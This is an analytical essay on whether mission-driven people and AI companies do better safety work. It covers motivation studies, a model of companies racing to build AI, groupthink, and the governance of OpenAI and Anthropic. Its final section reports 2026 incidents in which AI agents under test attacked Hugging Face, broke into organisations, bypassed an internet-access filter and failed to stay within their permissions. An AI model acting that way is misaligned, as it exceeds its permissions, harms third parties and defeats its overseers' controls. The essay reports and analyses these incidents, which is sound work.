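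The Mexican result has a different explanation. Dal Bó and colleagues show that a higher wage can attract more motivated applicants if abler people are also more public-spirited. Suppose that three people value public service at 1, 2 and 3, and could earn 3, 5 and 7 elsewhere. The lowest wages they would accept are then 2, 3 and 4, so raising the wage from 2 to 3 adds an applicant who is both abler and more motivated than the first. If ability and motivation were unrelated, a low wage would attract mainly people who cared enough to give up better offers, and a higher wage would bring in people who cared less.

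In Mexico, raising the salary by a third also brought in 26% more applications and made selected candidates 35% more likely to become employees. But the evidence that higher pay did not attract less motivated applicants comes from tests taken during recruitment, and abler applicants may have been better at guessing the answers an employer wanted.

Questionnaires of this kind seem to predict how people behave at work. *Personalities and public sector performance (2015)* finds that doctors in Punjab, Pakistan, who scored higher on public service motivation and certain personality traits turned up to work more often and falsified inspection reports less. This is encouraging for an employer who needs honest reports, but it does not show that the scores would stay informative once applicants knew that a well-paid job depended on them.

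### Choosing among the applicants

Unlike the other studies, the Zambian experiment followed recruits into their jobs. In 2010 the government was creating a new post in remote communities and had not yet settled the salary, so the recruitment posters did not mention pay. One version promised skills and a career alongside doctors and nurses, while the other invited people to serve their community. Once hired, everybody received the same information about careers and trained together for a year. By the end of training, the two groups no longer differed in how important they thought the career benefits were, so later differences in performance probably came from the kind of people each poster had attracted.

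The career posters attracted less prosocial applicants on average, similar to the result in Uganda. However, the most talented applicants were just as prosocial under either poster, and hiring panels weighted talent heavily. Hires from the career group were therefore more talented than the other hires and equally prosocial. They made 29% more household visits and held twice as many community meetings, and the share of young children who were underweight fell by 25% in the places they served.

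Ashraf and colleagues explain why the most talented applicants were not motivated mainly by personal gain. Talented people have better alternatives, so those who apply for a modest job in a remote village probably care about the work. A panel that selects for talent therefore also gets motivated people, whereas one that picked applicants at random could well miss them. Few of the health assistants realised their career prospects. By 2019, only 5 of the original 307 had applied for the further training that leads to higher posts.

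This suggests that an employer can safely offer attractive terms if it can recognise ability and hires the most able applicants. Safety employers can judge some kinds of ability from past research or a trial task. But the reasoning only holds if the job pays less than the most able applicants could get elsewhere. An applicant who turns down an offer of 10 to take a job that pays 6 must value the work at 4 or more. If the job also pays 10, an applicant who takes it may not value the work at all. An AI company that matches the best commercial salaries therefore learns less about its applicants' motives than a nonprofit that pays half as much, although the people the nonprofit most needs may never apply.

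### Does payment weaken existing motivation?

Payment might affect who takes a job and also change the motivation of people who already have it. For example, a nurse who used to stay late out of kindness might start to think of it as overtime. Economists call this change in motivation crowding out. It differs from the two-task problem, where the worker's motivation stays intact.

Carpenter and Gong found no evidence of crowding out, though they acknowledge that other researchers have found a good deal. Students working for their preferred candidate produced slightly more letters when they were paid per letter.

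The experiment in Pakistan is more informative because it also measured unpaid tasks. Workers who had both the bonus and the mission sessions visited fewer households than those who had only the bonus, but they did just as well on the unpaid tasks as workers who had only the sessions. That would be surprising if the money had crowded out their motivation. They also spent more time on visits about maternal and child health and travelled to more distant homes. Khan concludes that they gave up part of the bonus to do the rest of their job properly. A year later, when tested on their willingness to do additional work, they still showed more commitment than workers who had not attended the sessions.

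This is good evidence that a small bonus need not damage motivation. We can't infer much from it about large bonuses, because the largest bonus anyone in Haripur could earn was 2.9% of a modest salary.

### Highly paid experts and unseen work

The people in these experiments were in a very different financial position from a machine-learning researcher choosing between several lucrative offers. The Zambian health assistants started on about $290 a month, and the students earned about $26 for an hour. At those levels, higher pay may let someone take a job she already wanted. Nobody has run a comparable experiment in which the higher offer would make the applicant rich.

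The performance pay also rewarded people for doing more of what the mission required, whether letters or household visits. Shares in an AI company may do the reverse, because they can gain value from a release that a careful tester would delay. A closer experiment would have paid the Pakistani health workers for each household they skipped and measured how many they visited anyway.

Finally, somebody could check the work in each of these studies. Carpenter and Gong counted envelopes, and Ashraf and colleagues had survey teams measure children. Even in Haripur, where managers did not monitor the visits, the families knew whether anyone had come, and Khan could ask them. By contrast, if a safety tester gives up after ten attempts to make a model misbehave, there may be no one who can report the attempts she skipped.

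## How can a sincere provider still fail the people relying on it?

People who care about safety and would work just as carefully with nobody watching could still let a buyer down. Their idea of safety may differ from the buyer's, or they may fear that a worse developer will get there first and so accept a risk the buyer would refuse. Feeling virtuous may make them careless about routine duties, and colleagues who share a conviction may persuade each other to dismiss bad news.

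### The bias that makes people work hard

Prendergast (2007), in *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, argues that a government should often hire officials who do not share its preferences. The officials in his model decide whether a client should get something, such as a visa or a welfare payment, and it takes effort to find out whether the client deserves it. Since their pay barely depends on the result, they work hard only if they care what happens to the client.

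The same logic applies to testers who decide whether AI models are safe enough to release. As an illustration, suppose developers submit 100 models, half of them dangerous, and want them all approved. A careless tester judges 60% correctly and a careful one 90%. Developers complain about wrongful refusals and get half of them reversed, but nobody complains about wrongful approvals, so the government catches only one in ten.

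| | Safe models approved | Dangerous models approved | Total approvals | Mistakes left standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless tester | 40 | 18 | 58 | 28 |
| Careful tester | 47.5 | 4.5 | 52 | 7 |
| Tester who refuses everything | 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 |

Developers get more approvals from careless testers. A tester who sympathises with them therefore has a reason to be careless, and one who distrusts them has a reason to work hard. Prendergast uses this reasoning to explain why tax inspectors and police officers tend to be suspicious of the people they deal with. Sympathy works better when the client also wants the right answer, as a patient does when a doctor is considering heart surgery. An earlier draft, *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (2004), cites a survey of social workers in which 83% considered service to clients important and only 9% mentioned an obligation to taxpayers.

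The draft assumes that the government can see the official's evidence, so her recommendation cannot contradict it. A safety tester's recommendation often can, because she may be the only person who knows what her evidence shows. If she distrusts developers, she can refuse every model and cut approvals to 25 without doing any work. She then makes nearly as many mistakes as the careless tester. Her distrust is useful only if somebody else can inspect her evidence.

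Self-selection makes this worse. In the draft's model, the job attracts both the people the government most wants and those it least wants, while people with moderate views stay away. An opponent of the policy gains by taking a post that a more diligent official would otherwise fill. An agency that approved AI models might similarly attract both people who wanted good decisions and people who wanted no model released at all. The result assumes that applicants care about the outcome regardless of who causes it. Few pacifists, for example, would want to join an army and shoot badly, even though doing so could reduce the killing.

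Bias can also be useful when it offsets another influence. In *Misaligned Agents*, Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026) consider a manager who divides resources between a goal the company can measure well and one it cannot. Suppose a board wants to split its resources equally between products and safety, but pays the chief executive a bonus for sales. If the bonus shifts her spending 30 percentage points towards products, an executive who shares the board's view will spend 80% on products. One who would have spent 20% on products without the bonus will spend 50%, as the board wanted.

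This is a good argument for appointing a chief executive who cares more about safety than the board does. It does not apply to a tester on a flat salary, because she has no bonus for her bias to offset. Chaigneau and Sahuguet find that a company should prefer a manager who shares its aims if its measures are uninformative, or if the manager has no information that the company lacks.

A provider that agreed with the buyer at first may also resist a later change of plan. In Besley and Ghatak's model, a funder's expected gain depends on how much success is worth to him and the researcher combined. If it is worth 0.6 to him and 0.3 to her, he gains about 0.20. Suppose a new research direction would be worth 0.7 to him but only 0.15 to her. The sum falls from 0.9 to 0.85 and his gain to 0.18, so he keeps the old project even though he thinks the new one matters more. Besley and Ghatak suggest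 that advocacy groups can be rigid for the same reason. The problem fades as people who like the new direction replace those who don't, but that takes time.

Some of the drift towards the researcher's preferences may be deliberate. *Optimal Contracting with Endogenous Project Mission* finds that when a contract cannot specify effort, the best available contract moves the mission closer to what the agent wants. A funder who cannot check how hard a safety group works may therefore have to let it study what it likes.

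### When the mission justifies racing

Differences in mission are more dangerous between competing developers, because each may see the other's success as a threat. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so a team can improve its chances by cutting safety. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

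In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is called enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth se to it. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. It stops cutting when the two effects balance, at se/μ = 1/n, which gives

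s = μ/(en)

or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. For two teams with μ = 1, the chance of disaster is as follows.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

Greater enmity makes the race more dangerous whatever the teams know, and adding teams usually does too. With enmity at 1 and no information, a third team raises the risk from 50% to 67%, and five teams bring it to 80%. Information also raises the risk, because teams that know they are weak or closely matched have more reason to cut safety.

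In this model, a company's mission can raise or lower its enmity, which need not involve malice. A company that cares only about profit, and would earn nothing if a rival won, has an enmity of 1. One that wants AI to cure diseases, and doesn't mind who builds it, has an enmity near 0. But if its founders believe a rival would use AI to seize power, their concern for humanity gives them a high enmity too.

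A team may also want to win because it thinks its rival is reckless. If it puts its own risk of disaster at 20% and its rival's at 40%, it would rather raise its own risk to 39% than lose, even if it bears the rival no ill will. If the rival makes the same estimates in reverse, both have a sincere reason to race, although they can't both be right.

Companies that build advanced AI because they worry about it have publicly defended that choice. OpenAI's *Charter* (2018) states that to address AI's effects on society the company "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocacy alone would not be enough. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) calls the company's strategy a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have "safety-focused AI developers at the frontier" than to leave that position to others. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) also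 argues that researchers can study some safety problems only on very capable models.

The racing model gives this argument some support. Suppose everyone knows that one team leads by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up must cut its own safety below s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets an outcome worth s(1 − e), where e is its enmity towards the leader. Overtaking is not worthwhile if s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, so the leader can be as safe as Δ/e without losing its place. With a lead of 0.4, it can choose a safety level of 0.8 if e is 0.5, but only 0.4 if e is 1. Because the limit depends on the runner-up's enmity, a safety-minded leader needs its rivals' trust as well as a lead.

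The weak point is the assumption that powerful AI is coming regardless. A new company adds another team, which the model predicts will increase the danger unless the company replaces a worse one, slows the others down or earns their trust. It is also uncertain whether being first matters so much. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that companies that enter a market later can learn from the leader's research and often do better. They also note that development may be a perpetual race to stay ahead. In that case, a developer that postpones caution until it has won may never become cautious.

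Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, wrote that motives other than profit would rarely push against responsible development, so they treated a company driven only by profit as a kind of worst case. The racing model shows why their assumption may be too optimistic. Fines or lost customers can make a race unprofitable, but they are less likely to deter people who believe they are protecting the world from their competitors.

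Sincere people can find new reasons to continue a project when the original one disappears. Joseph Rotblat worked on the American atomic bomb because he feared that Germany would build one first. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalls learning in late 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their effort. He left, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. Some were curious whether the bomb would work, and others thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan. We can't infer from one wartime project how often this happens.

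### Does doing good make people careless?

A sincere provider may also relax its standards because it feels it has already done its share of good. Psychologists call this moral licensing. A researcher who has taken a pay cut to work on safety might feel entitled to skip some tedious paperwork.

The economists John List and Fatemeh Momeni tested for something similar by setting up a firm and hiring more than 1,500 people. Some worked under a policy of corporate social responsibility, in which a company does good beyond its ordinary business, for example by giving to charity. In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, they report that the policy led 24% more employees to shirk their main duties. The increase is relative, so if 25 in 100 workers would have shirked anyway, the policy would raise that to 31.

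List and Momeni think moral licensing fits the pattern of their results, but other explanations are possible. Workers might expect a generous employer to be lenient, or suppose that it can afford the loss. The good cause was also separate from the job. A safety tester who skips a test damages the cause she cares about, which should make licensing harder. In Khan's experiment in Pakistan, where the mission was the job itself, talking about the mission improved the work that nobody paid for.

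The wider evidence for moral licensing is weak. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies and found a fairly small average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. In *Has the Evidence for Moral Licensing Been Inflated by Publication Bias?*, Kuper and Bott (2019) tried to correct for journals' tendency to publish positive results. One method reduced the effect to 0.18, and another removed it entirely. Blanken and colleagues had also failed three times, once with 940 participants, to replicate a well-known experiment in which people who wrote about their own good qualities then gave less to charity.

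A good cause can also improve a workforce. *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* describes another experiment in which researchers created a firm, this time with over 1,100 job seekers. Advertising the work as socially oriented attracted more productive employees. Together, this evidence makes moral licensing a possible but not a likely cause of careless safety work, and a buyer should worry more about the other failures.

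### How a committed group hides bad news from itself

People who care about a project also have a reason to avoid learning that it is going wrong. Roland Bénabou (2013) models this in *Groupthink*, where people can accept bad news or explain it away. Explaining it away lets them feel more hope and less dread while they wait for the outcome, but it leads to worse decisions.

A simplified example shows how denial spreads. A team developing an AI model receives a worrying test result. Anyone who accepts it stops work, and anyone who explains it away continues, which takes 0.2 in effort. If the result were a false alarm and everyone continued, each member would gain 1. But the danger is real, and if everyone continues, each member will lose 2, with 0.5 coming from her own work and 1.5 from her colleagues'. Hope or dread about an outcome counts half as much as the outcome itself.

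Suppose all her colleagues accept the result. If she accepts it too, the project ends and she gets 0. If she explains it away, she gains 0.5 from hope, loses 0.2 to effort and later loses 0.5 through her own work. Her total would be −0.2, so she accepts the result.

Now suppose all her colleagues explain the result away. If she accepts it, she knows that she will lose 1.5 because of their work and that she can't prevent it. She loses 0.75 to dread and then the 1.5 itself, for a total of −2.25. If she joins them, she enjoys the hope, makes the effort and later loses the full 2, for a total of −1.7. Denial is now better for her, although everyone would be better off if they all accepted the result.

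| | Colleagues accept the news | Colleagues explain it away |
|---|---|---|
| She accepts it | 0 | −2.25 |
| She explains it away | −0.2 | −1.7 |

With these numbers, she is better off joining her colleagues once about 27% of them are in denial. Bénabou calls this mutually assured delusion. It arises because her colleagues' mistakes hurt her, which makes the truth more painful to face. If their persistence helped her even when the news was bad, their denial would make the truth easier to face and give her less reason to copy them.

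Denial also spreads more easily from leaders to staff than the other way round, since a leader's mistakes do more damage to everyone else. And caring about the mission makes the problem worse. A tester who is indifferent to the outcome has nothing to dread, so she has no reason to look away. (Shares in the company could have the same effect as devotion, because they give her something to lose.)

Most of the evidence comes from case studies, and the best known is the American space shuttle. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 *Challenger* explosion. In his appendix to its report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The managers' figure is hard to explain as an honest reading of the evidence,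 but they may have understood the danger and said otherwise to protect their budget. Delusion is also easy to find after a disaster, while nobody investigates the confident teams that turned out to be right.

An organisation can guard against denial by promising in advance to protect dissenters. Bénabou points out that it will be tempted to break this promise when it matters most, because once bad news arrives, the people in denial want dissenters to be quiet. The protection therefore has to be hard for them to withdraw.

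### Caring without competence

All of this assumes that the provider knows how to do the work. In the basic model, an agent who gets no bonus puts in effort equal to her motivation. To add skill, suppose that her chance of success is her skill k multiplied by her effort. Effort achieves less when she is less skilled, so she reduces it to k times her motivation, and her chance of success becomes k² times her motivation. With a motivation of 0.6 and full skill, she succeeds 60% of the time. With half the skill, she succeeds 15% of the time, the same as a fully skilled colleague with a quarter of her motivation.

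That calculation assumes she knows her limits. If she wrongly believes she is fully skilled, she works as hard as an expert and succeeds 30% of the time. She does better work than she would if she knew her limits, but her confidence may mislead whoever reads her report.

Pay that suits devoted people does not screen out incompetent ones. In *Work Ethic, Employment Contracts, and Firm Value*, Carlin and Gervais (2009) find that flat pay is best for diligent managers because it spares them financial risk, but that it also attracts shirkers and people with too little skill to be useful. An employer therefore has to select for ability separately, as the hiring panels in Zambia did. Carlin and Gervais also expect diligence to be most valuable to stable, bureaucratic firms with little room to grow, a description that does not fit AI developers well.

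### What an outsider could detect

Bias and incompetence are fairly easy to detect, because an outsider can give the provider a problem with a known answer. A buyer could give a tester one model with a hidden dangerous ability and another that experts have examined thoroughly and consider harmless. A tester who rejects both is probably biased, and one who passes both lacks either skill or diligence. This works only if the tester doesn't know which models are trials, and a few trials will reveal only large faults. A disagreement over what to study is even easier to detect, because a funder can compare the projects a group chose with those it turned down.

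A developer that races for the sake of its mission usually announces its reasons, but outsiders cannot see whether it would slow down if those reasons stopped applying. An outsider could ask it to state in advance which rivals it fears, how large a lead it needs and what evidence would change its mind, then compare those answers with what it does later. If the developer changes its conditions for slowing down each time it meets them, it is using the mission as an excuse to keep racing.

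Moral licensing would be almost impossible to identify in a single organisation. List and Momeni needed a large experiment to find its apparent effects, and they could not be sure of the cause. But a buyer can detect careless work without knowing its cause, by repeating a sample of the tests.

Groupthink is the hardest failure to detect by asking questions, because people who have deceived themselves will answer sincerely. An outsider is more likely to detect it if staff give their estimates separately, before hearing their colleagues' views. In *What Do You Care What Other People Think?* (1988), Feynman describes asking three NASA engineers and their manager to write down the chance that the shuttle's engines would cause a flight to fail. The engineers answered around 1 in 200 or 300. The manager avoided giving a number until Feynman pressed him, then said 1 in 100,000.

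## Have mission-driven AI companies behaved differently from ordinary ones when safety was costly?

OpenAI and Anthropic were both started by founders who said they wanted to protect humanity from badly made AI, and both adopted unusual legal structures to hold themselves to that goal. Google and Meta are ordinary companies. xAI is harder to classify because Elon Musk set it up as a public benefit corporation, but it had given up that status by May 2024, according to CNBC's *Elon Musk's xAI secretly dropped its benefit corporation status while fighting OpenAI* (2025). If motivation affects AI developers as the models of mission-motivated organisations predict, OpenAI and Anthropic should have sacrificed more for safety than the other three, particularly when nobody could force them to.

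Their stated intentions cannot settle this. Better evidence comes from occasions when a promise became expensive to keep.

### What became of OpenAI's promises

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 it wanted billions of dollars for computers and staff, so it created a company under the nonprofit's control that could take investors' money. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised anything beyond that to the nonprofit (*OpenAI LP*, 2019). This was a loose version of the non-distribution constraint, because the cap would have no effect until the company became enormously valuable, and by then investors would have a strong reason to get rid of it.

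In July 2023 OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would work out how to control AI systems much cleverer than people. It pledged the team, over four years, 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Less than a year later the team's two leaders resigned and OpenAI disbanded it. Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said that the team never received that share and that the company repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

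An outsider might expect to be able to verify such a promise, since chips are easy to count. But OpenAI did not state how much computing power it had secured, or how much the team should get in each year, so nobody outside could have proved a breach by May 2024. Anyone who wanted to enforce a promise like this would need a number of chip-hours per quarter and an auditor with access to the records. (OpenAI had other staff working on safety, so the missing chips do not show that it neglected the subject altogether.)

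In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the company. OpenAI was incorporated in Delaware and had its offices in California, so it needed the attorneys general of both states, who supervise charities there, not to object. The table is based on a comparison by Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the proposal.

| | 2019–2025 | OpenAI's proposal, December 2024 | Outcome, October 2025 |
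|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Does the nonprofit control the company? | Yes, including its management | No | Only in safety and security decisions, though it also appoints the company's directors |

OpenAI's for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, still under the nonprofit, after an investigation that California's attorney general told Fortune (2025) had lasted a year and a half. The change removed the caps on investors' returns. In exchange, the nonprofit received shares that OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) valued at about $130 billion.

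Under the terms OpenAI signed with the California Department of Justice (2025), the company's directors must consider only the mission when deciding on safety and security, rather than balancing it against shareholders' financial interests as they usually would. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that a committee of the nonprofit's board can also stop a release. Delaware required at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including that committee's chair, to be off the company's board within a year, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

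The states can also monitor the company. According to *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, the nonprofit's directors meet with the attorneys general every six months, and the company's senior staff meet with them every quarter. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before anyone restricts its rights, and the attorneys general can go to court over disputes.

These terms go well beyond Delaware's statute, but they leave gaps. OpenAI's directors initially decide which questions count as safety questions. They could treat launching a model a month early as a commercial matter, even if that month would have been spent on testing. Accounts also differ on how firmly the nonprofit controls the company's board. Mondaq's *CA and DE AGs secure safety and oversight commitments* describes the nonprofit's right to remove directors as exclusive, whereas Not For Private Gain describes it as shared.

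OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, although a staff revolt brought him back within days. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, therefore slightly overstated the case when he called the nonprofit's control "illusory". His reason was that he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company.

OpenAI's managers tried to escape the nonprofit's control even though the company began as a nonprofit. That origin gave two state officials the power to bargain over the terms, and *The OpenAI governance transition* credits them with substantial concessions. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, the nonprofit form works by changing what the founder wants to do, but at OpenAI, to the extent it worked, it seems to have done so by giving outsiders a right to intervene.

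Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, accused Altman and a colleague of turning a nonprofit into a company and keeping the money, which is roughly the abuse Glaeser and Shleifer had warned about. He lost in May 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026) reports that a jury unanimously found he had sued too late and that the judge adopted its verdict. She dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust as "untimely", according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*.

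So the court never decided whether the conversion was lawful. Musk announced an appeal. According to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, he had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, and the two sides disagreed about when he should have realised what was happening. Mission drift generally makes it difficult to know when to sue, because a donor has little to complain about at the first small change but may be too late by the time the change is obvious.

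### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI in 2020 and set up a public benefit corporation rather than a charity. The attorneys general therefore had no charitable assets to protect, and the founders had to design their own check. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five people with no financial stake in the company. At first the trust could choose one of five directors. That number would rise to three as time passed and the company raised money, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

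NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* reports that Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026. Its prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), divides the votes among five classes of shares.

| Holder | What the holder's votes decide | Claim on profits from these shares |
|---|---|---|
| The trust (Class T, one share) | Who fills a majority of the board's seats | None |
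| The founders' jointly owned company (Class F, one share) | 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the remaining directors | None |
| Public investors, founders and other ordinary shareholders (Class A) | The other 49.9% | Yes |
| Employees other than the founders (Class E) | A few special matters | None |
| Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google (Class N) | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

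Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC' to promote* reports that the trust elects four of the board's seven directors. The founders can decide the elections of the other three, who are chief executive Dario Amodei, president Daniela Amodei (his sister), and one person the company had not yet named.

The trust had the right to elect four directors, but *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that one of those seats was vacant in early October, before the listing. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and under the charter then in force the chief executive, Amodei, broke any tie. Accounts that credit the trust with a majority are right about its powers, but for a time it did not have one in practice. A slow search for a director could therefore weaken the trust as much as a change in the rules.

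The trust's power over the company is also indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to the prospectus, the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. NDTV Profit explains that it also cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. It would have to replace directors until it had a board willing to do so. This might work in a long dispute over the company's direction, but it is far too slow for a dispute over a release planned for next week.

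It is unclear whether Anthropic's trustees would recognise a dangerous model. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four in office as the head of a global health charity, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, with one seat empty. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers the trust good at governance but not a body for AI safety. The trustees would also have to learn of any danger from the people they supervise.

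### How the founders could remove the trust

Critics have long asked whether the trust could survive a real conflict. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that shareholders could apparently overrule it and that Anthropic had not published the details. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes an older charter that set one threshold for changing the trust's terms at 85% of the voting power.

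Since the listing, according to NPR, dissolving the trust requires the consent of all seven founders and a majority vote of voting shareholders. If the founders' 50.1% counted towards that majority, the second condition would add nothing. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor whom NPR interviewed, describes the founders and employees as potential allies against the trustees, and thezvi also thinks the founders would need the employees. This suggests that the founders cannot dissolve the trust alone.

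These rules protect the trust well against investors, who cannot remove it without the founders, and they let a single founder save it. But they offer little protection if the founders all make the same mistake. Groupthink of the kind Bénabou describes is a real risk among seven people who have worked closely together for years. The trust would be most valuable when all seven agreed that a risky model was safe, which is also when they could most easily agree to remove it.

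The founders' power is also limited. If a majority of them cannot agree on how to cast their joint vote, it follows the votes of the ordinary shareholders, so a split could let investors decide. The special share lapses once the number of remaining founders has been below three for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a takeover harder.

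### Does giving away the money help?

Anthropic's founders have pledged to give 80% of their shares in the company to charitable causes. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 240 million shares for each founder, and NPR valued each stake at more than $20 billion after the listing. Together, the founders own roughly a tenth of the company.

In the earlier release example, a manager makes the right decision when his concern for the public, divided by his share of the profits, is between 2/3 and 2. Suppose a founder's ratio is 0.5, so he releases every model. If he gives 80% of his shares to charity and does not care about the donated money, his ratio rises to 2.5 and he holds every model back. But a founder who chooses the charities probably does care. If he values a donated dollar half as much as one of his own, his effective stake in the profits falls only to 60% of its original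 size. His ratio is then 0.83, and he decides correctly.

A founder's pledge to donate his wealth does not reduce his incentive to raise the share price if he values a donated dollar as much as one he keeps. If he believes his donations will cure diseases, he has a sincere reason to want a high share price, and so to release a model that a poorer or less generous person would have held back. The pledge is good evidence that the founders want more than personal wealth, but weaker evidence that they will accept a loss for the sake of safety. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which holds about 5% of the company, has the same interest in a high share price.

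The founders' control does not depend on keeping their shares. Lichtenberg explains that a founder could give away 98% of his holding and still have a say over the 50.1% vote, which at least removes one reason to delay the donations.

### A promise to pause, and its withdrawal

Anthropic's best-known safety promise was its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied the training of more powerful models to the safeguards it had ready. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes Anthropic as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the safeguards fell behind. A critic cited there says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Ulysses tied to the mast.

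Unlike Ulysses, who had ordered his crew to ignore him if he asked to be untied, Anthropic could rewrite its own policy, and it did so in February 2026. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped the general promise to pause, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

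The racing model gives this change some support if the rival is reckless. An open change of policy is also more honest than a quiet breach. But if three companies are level and each will pause only with a significant lead, none of them will pause, even though the model predicts that close races are especially dangerous. The company also judges the size of its own lead, and it has an interest in the answer.

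Anthropic's later statements differ on how far it would slow down for safety. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". thezvi reads the prospectus as promising much less, with Anthropic admitting embedded outside evaluators on its own but slowing down only if the whole industry does. The prospectus deserves more weight because a company has strong legal reasons to make it accurate. If Anthropic later slowed down alone while a rival overtook it, Amodei's promise would prove the better guide.

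### What the companies gave up in 2026

Several developers accepted delays in 2026, including OpenAI, which did so after an accident. In July, agents it was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only after Hugging Face had made it public. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

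In September another agent bypassed a filter on its internet access during training. OpenAI then paused most other work in which its most capable models could use tools, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Soon afterwards OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

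Similarly, Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a company post, describes a halt to hacking tests by outside evaluators and a pause of several weeks in the company's riskier training.

We can better judge how much of this came from the mission by asking what a company that cared only about money would have done with the same information.

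| Decision in 2026 | Had something already gone wrong in public? | Reasons besides the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic refuses some military uses of its models (February) | No | Its reputation with staff and customers |
| Anthropic restricts access to its Mythos model (April) | No | Liability if hackers used it |
| OpenAI pauses some training (August) | Yes | Liability, and the security of its own systems |
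| Anthropic pauses some training and testing (August) | Yes | The same |
| OpenAI pauses more work and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Yes | The same, and official investigations |
| Meta delays a Muse model (by September) | Unclear | An expensive settlement over children's safety |

The pauses of August and September are weak evidence about the effect of mission. Breaking into another organisation's computers can be a crime, and a company whose product has just done it has ordinary reasons to switch the product off. By September OpenAI also faced a Senate inquiry, and Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) confirmed an FTC investigation. Outsiders mostly have to rely on the companies' own accounts of how much work stopped and for how long.

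Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is somewhat better evidence, because OpenAI found the fault in its own tests before it could harm any customers. But a second public failure after that summer would have been very expensive, so a purely commercial company might well have waited too.

Delaying a model over safety doesn't by itself distinguish a mission-driven company from an ordinary one. Meta is the most useful comparison because its shareholders have no trust or charity above them. Mark Zuckerberg said the company had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). According to Reuters, Meta had recently agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, so it had fresh evidence of how much harm can cost a company. Google also limited access to its new model, Gemini 4 Argon,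 when it announced the model in September.

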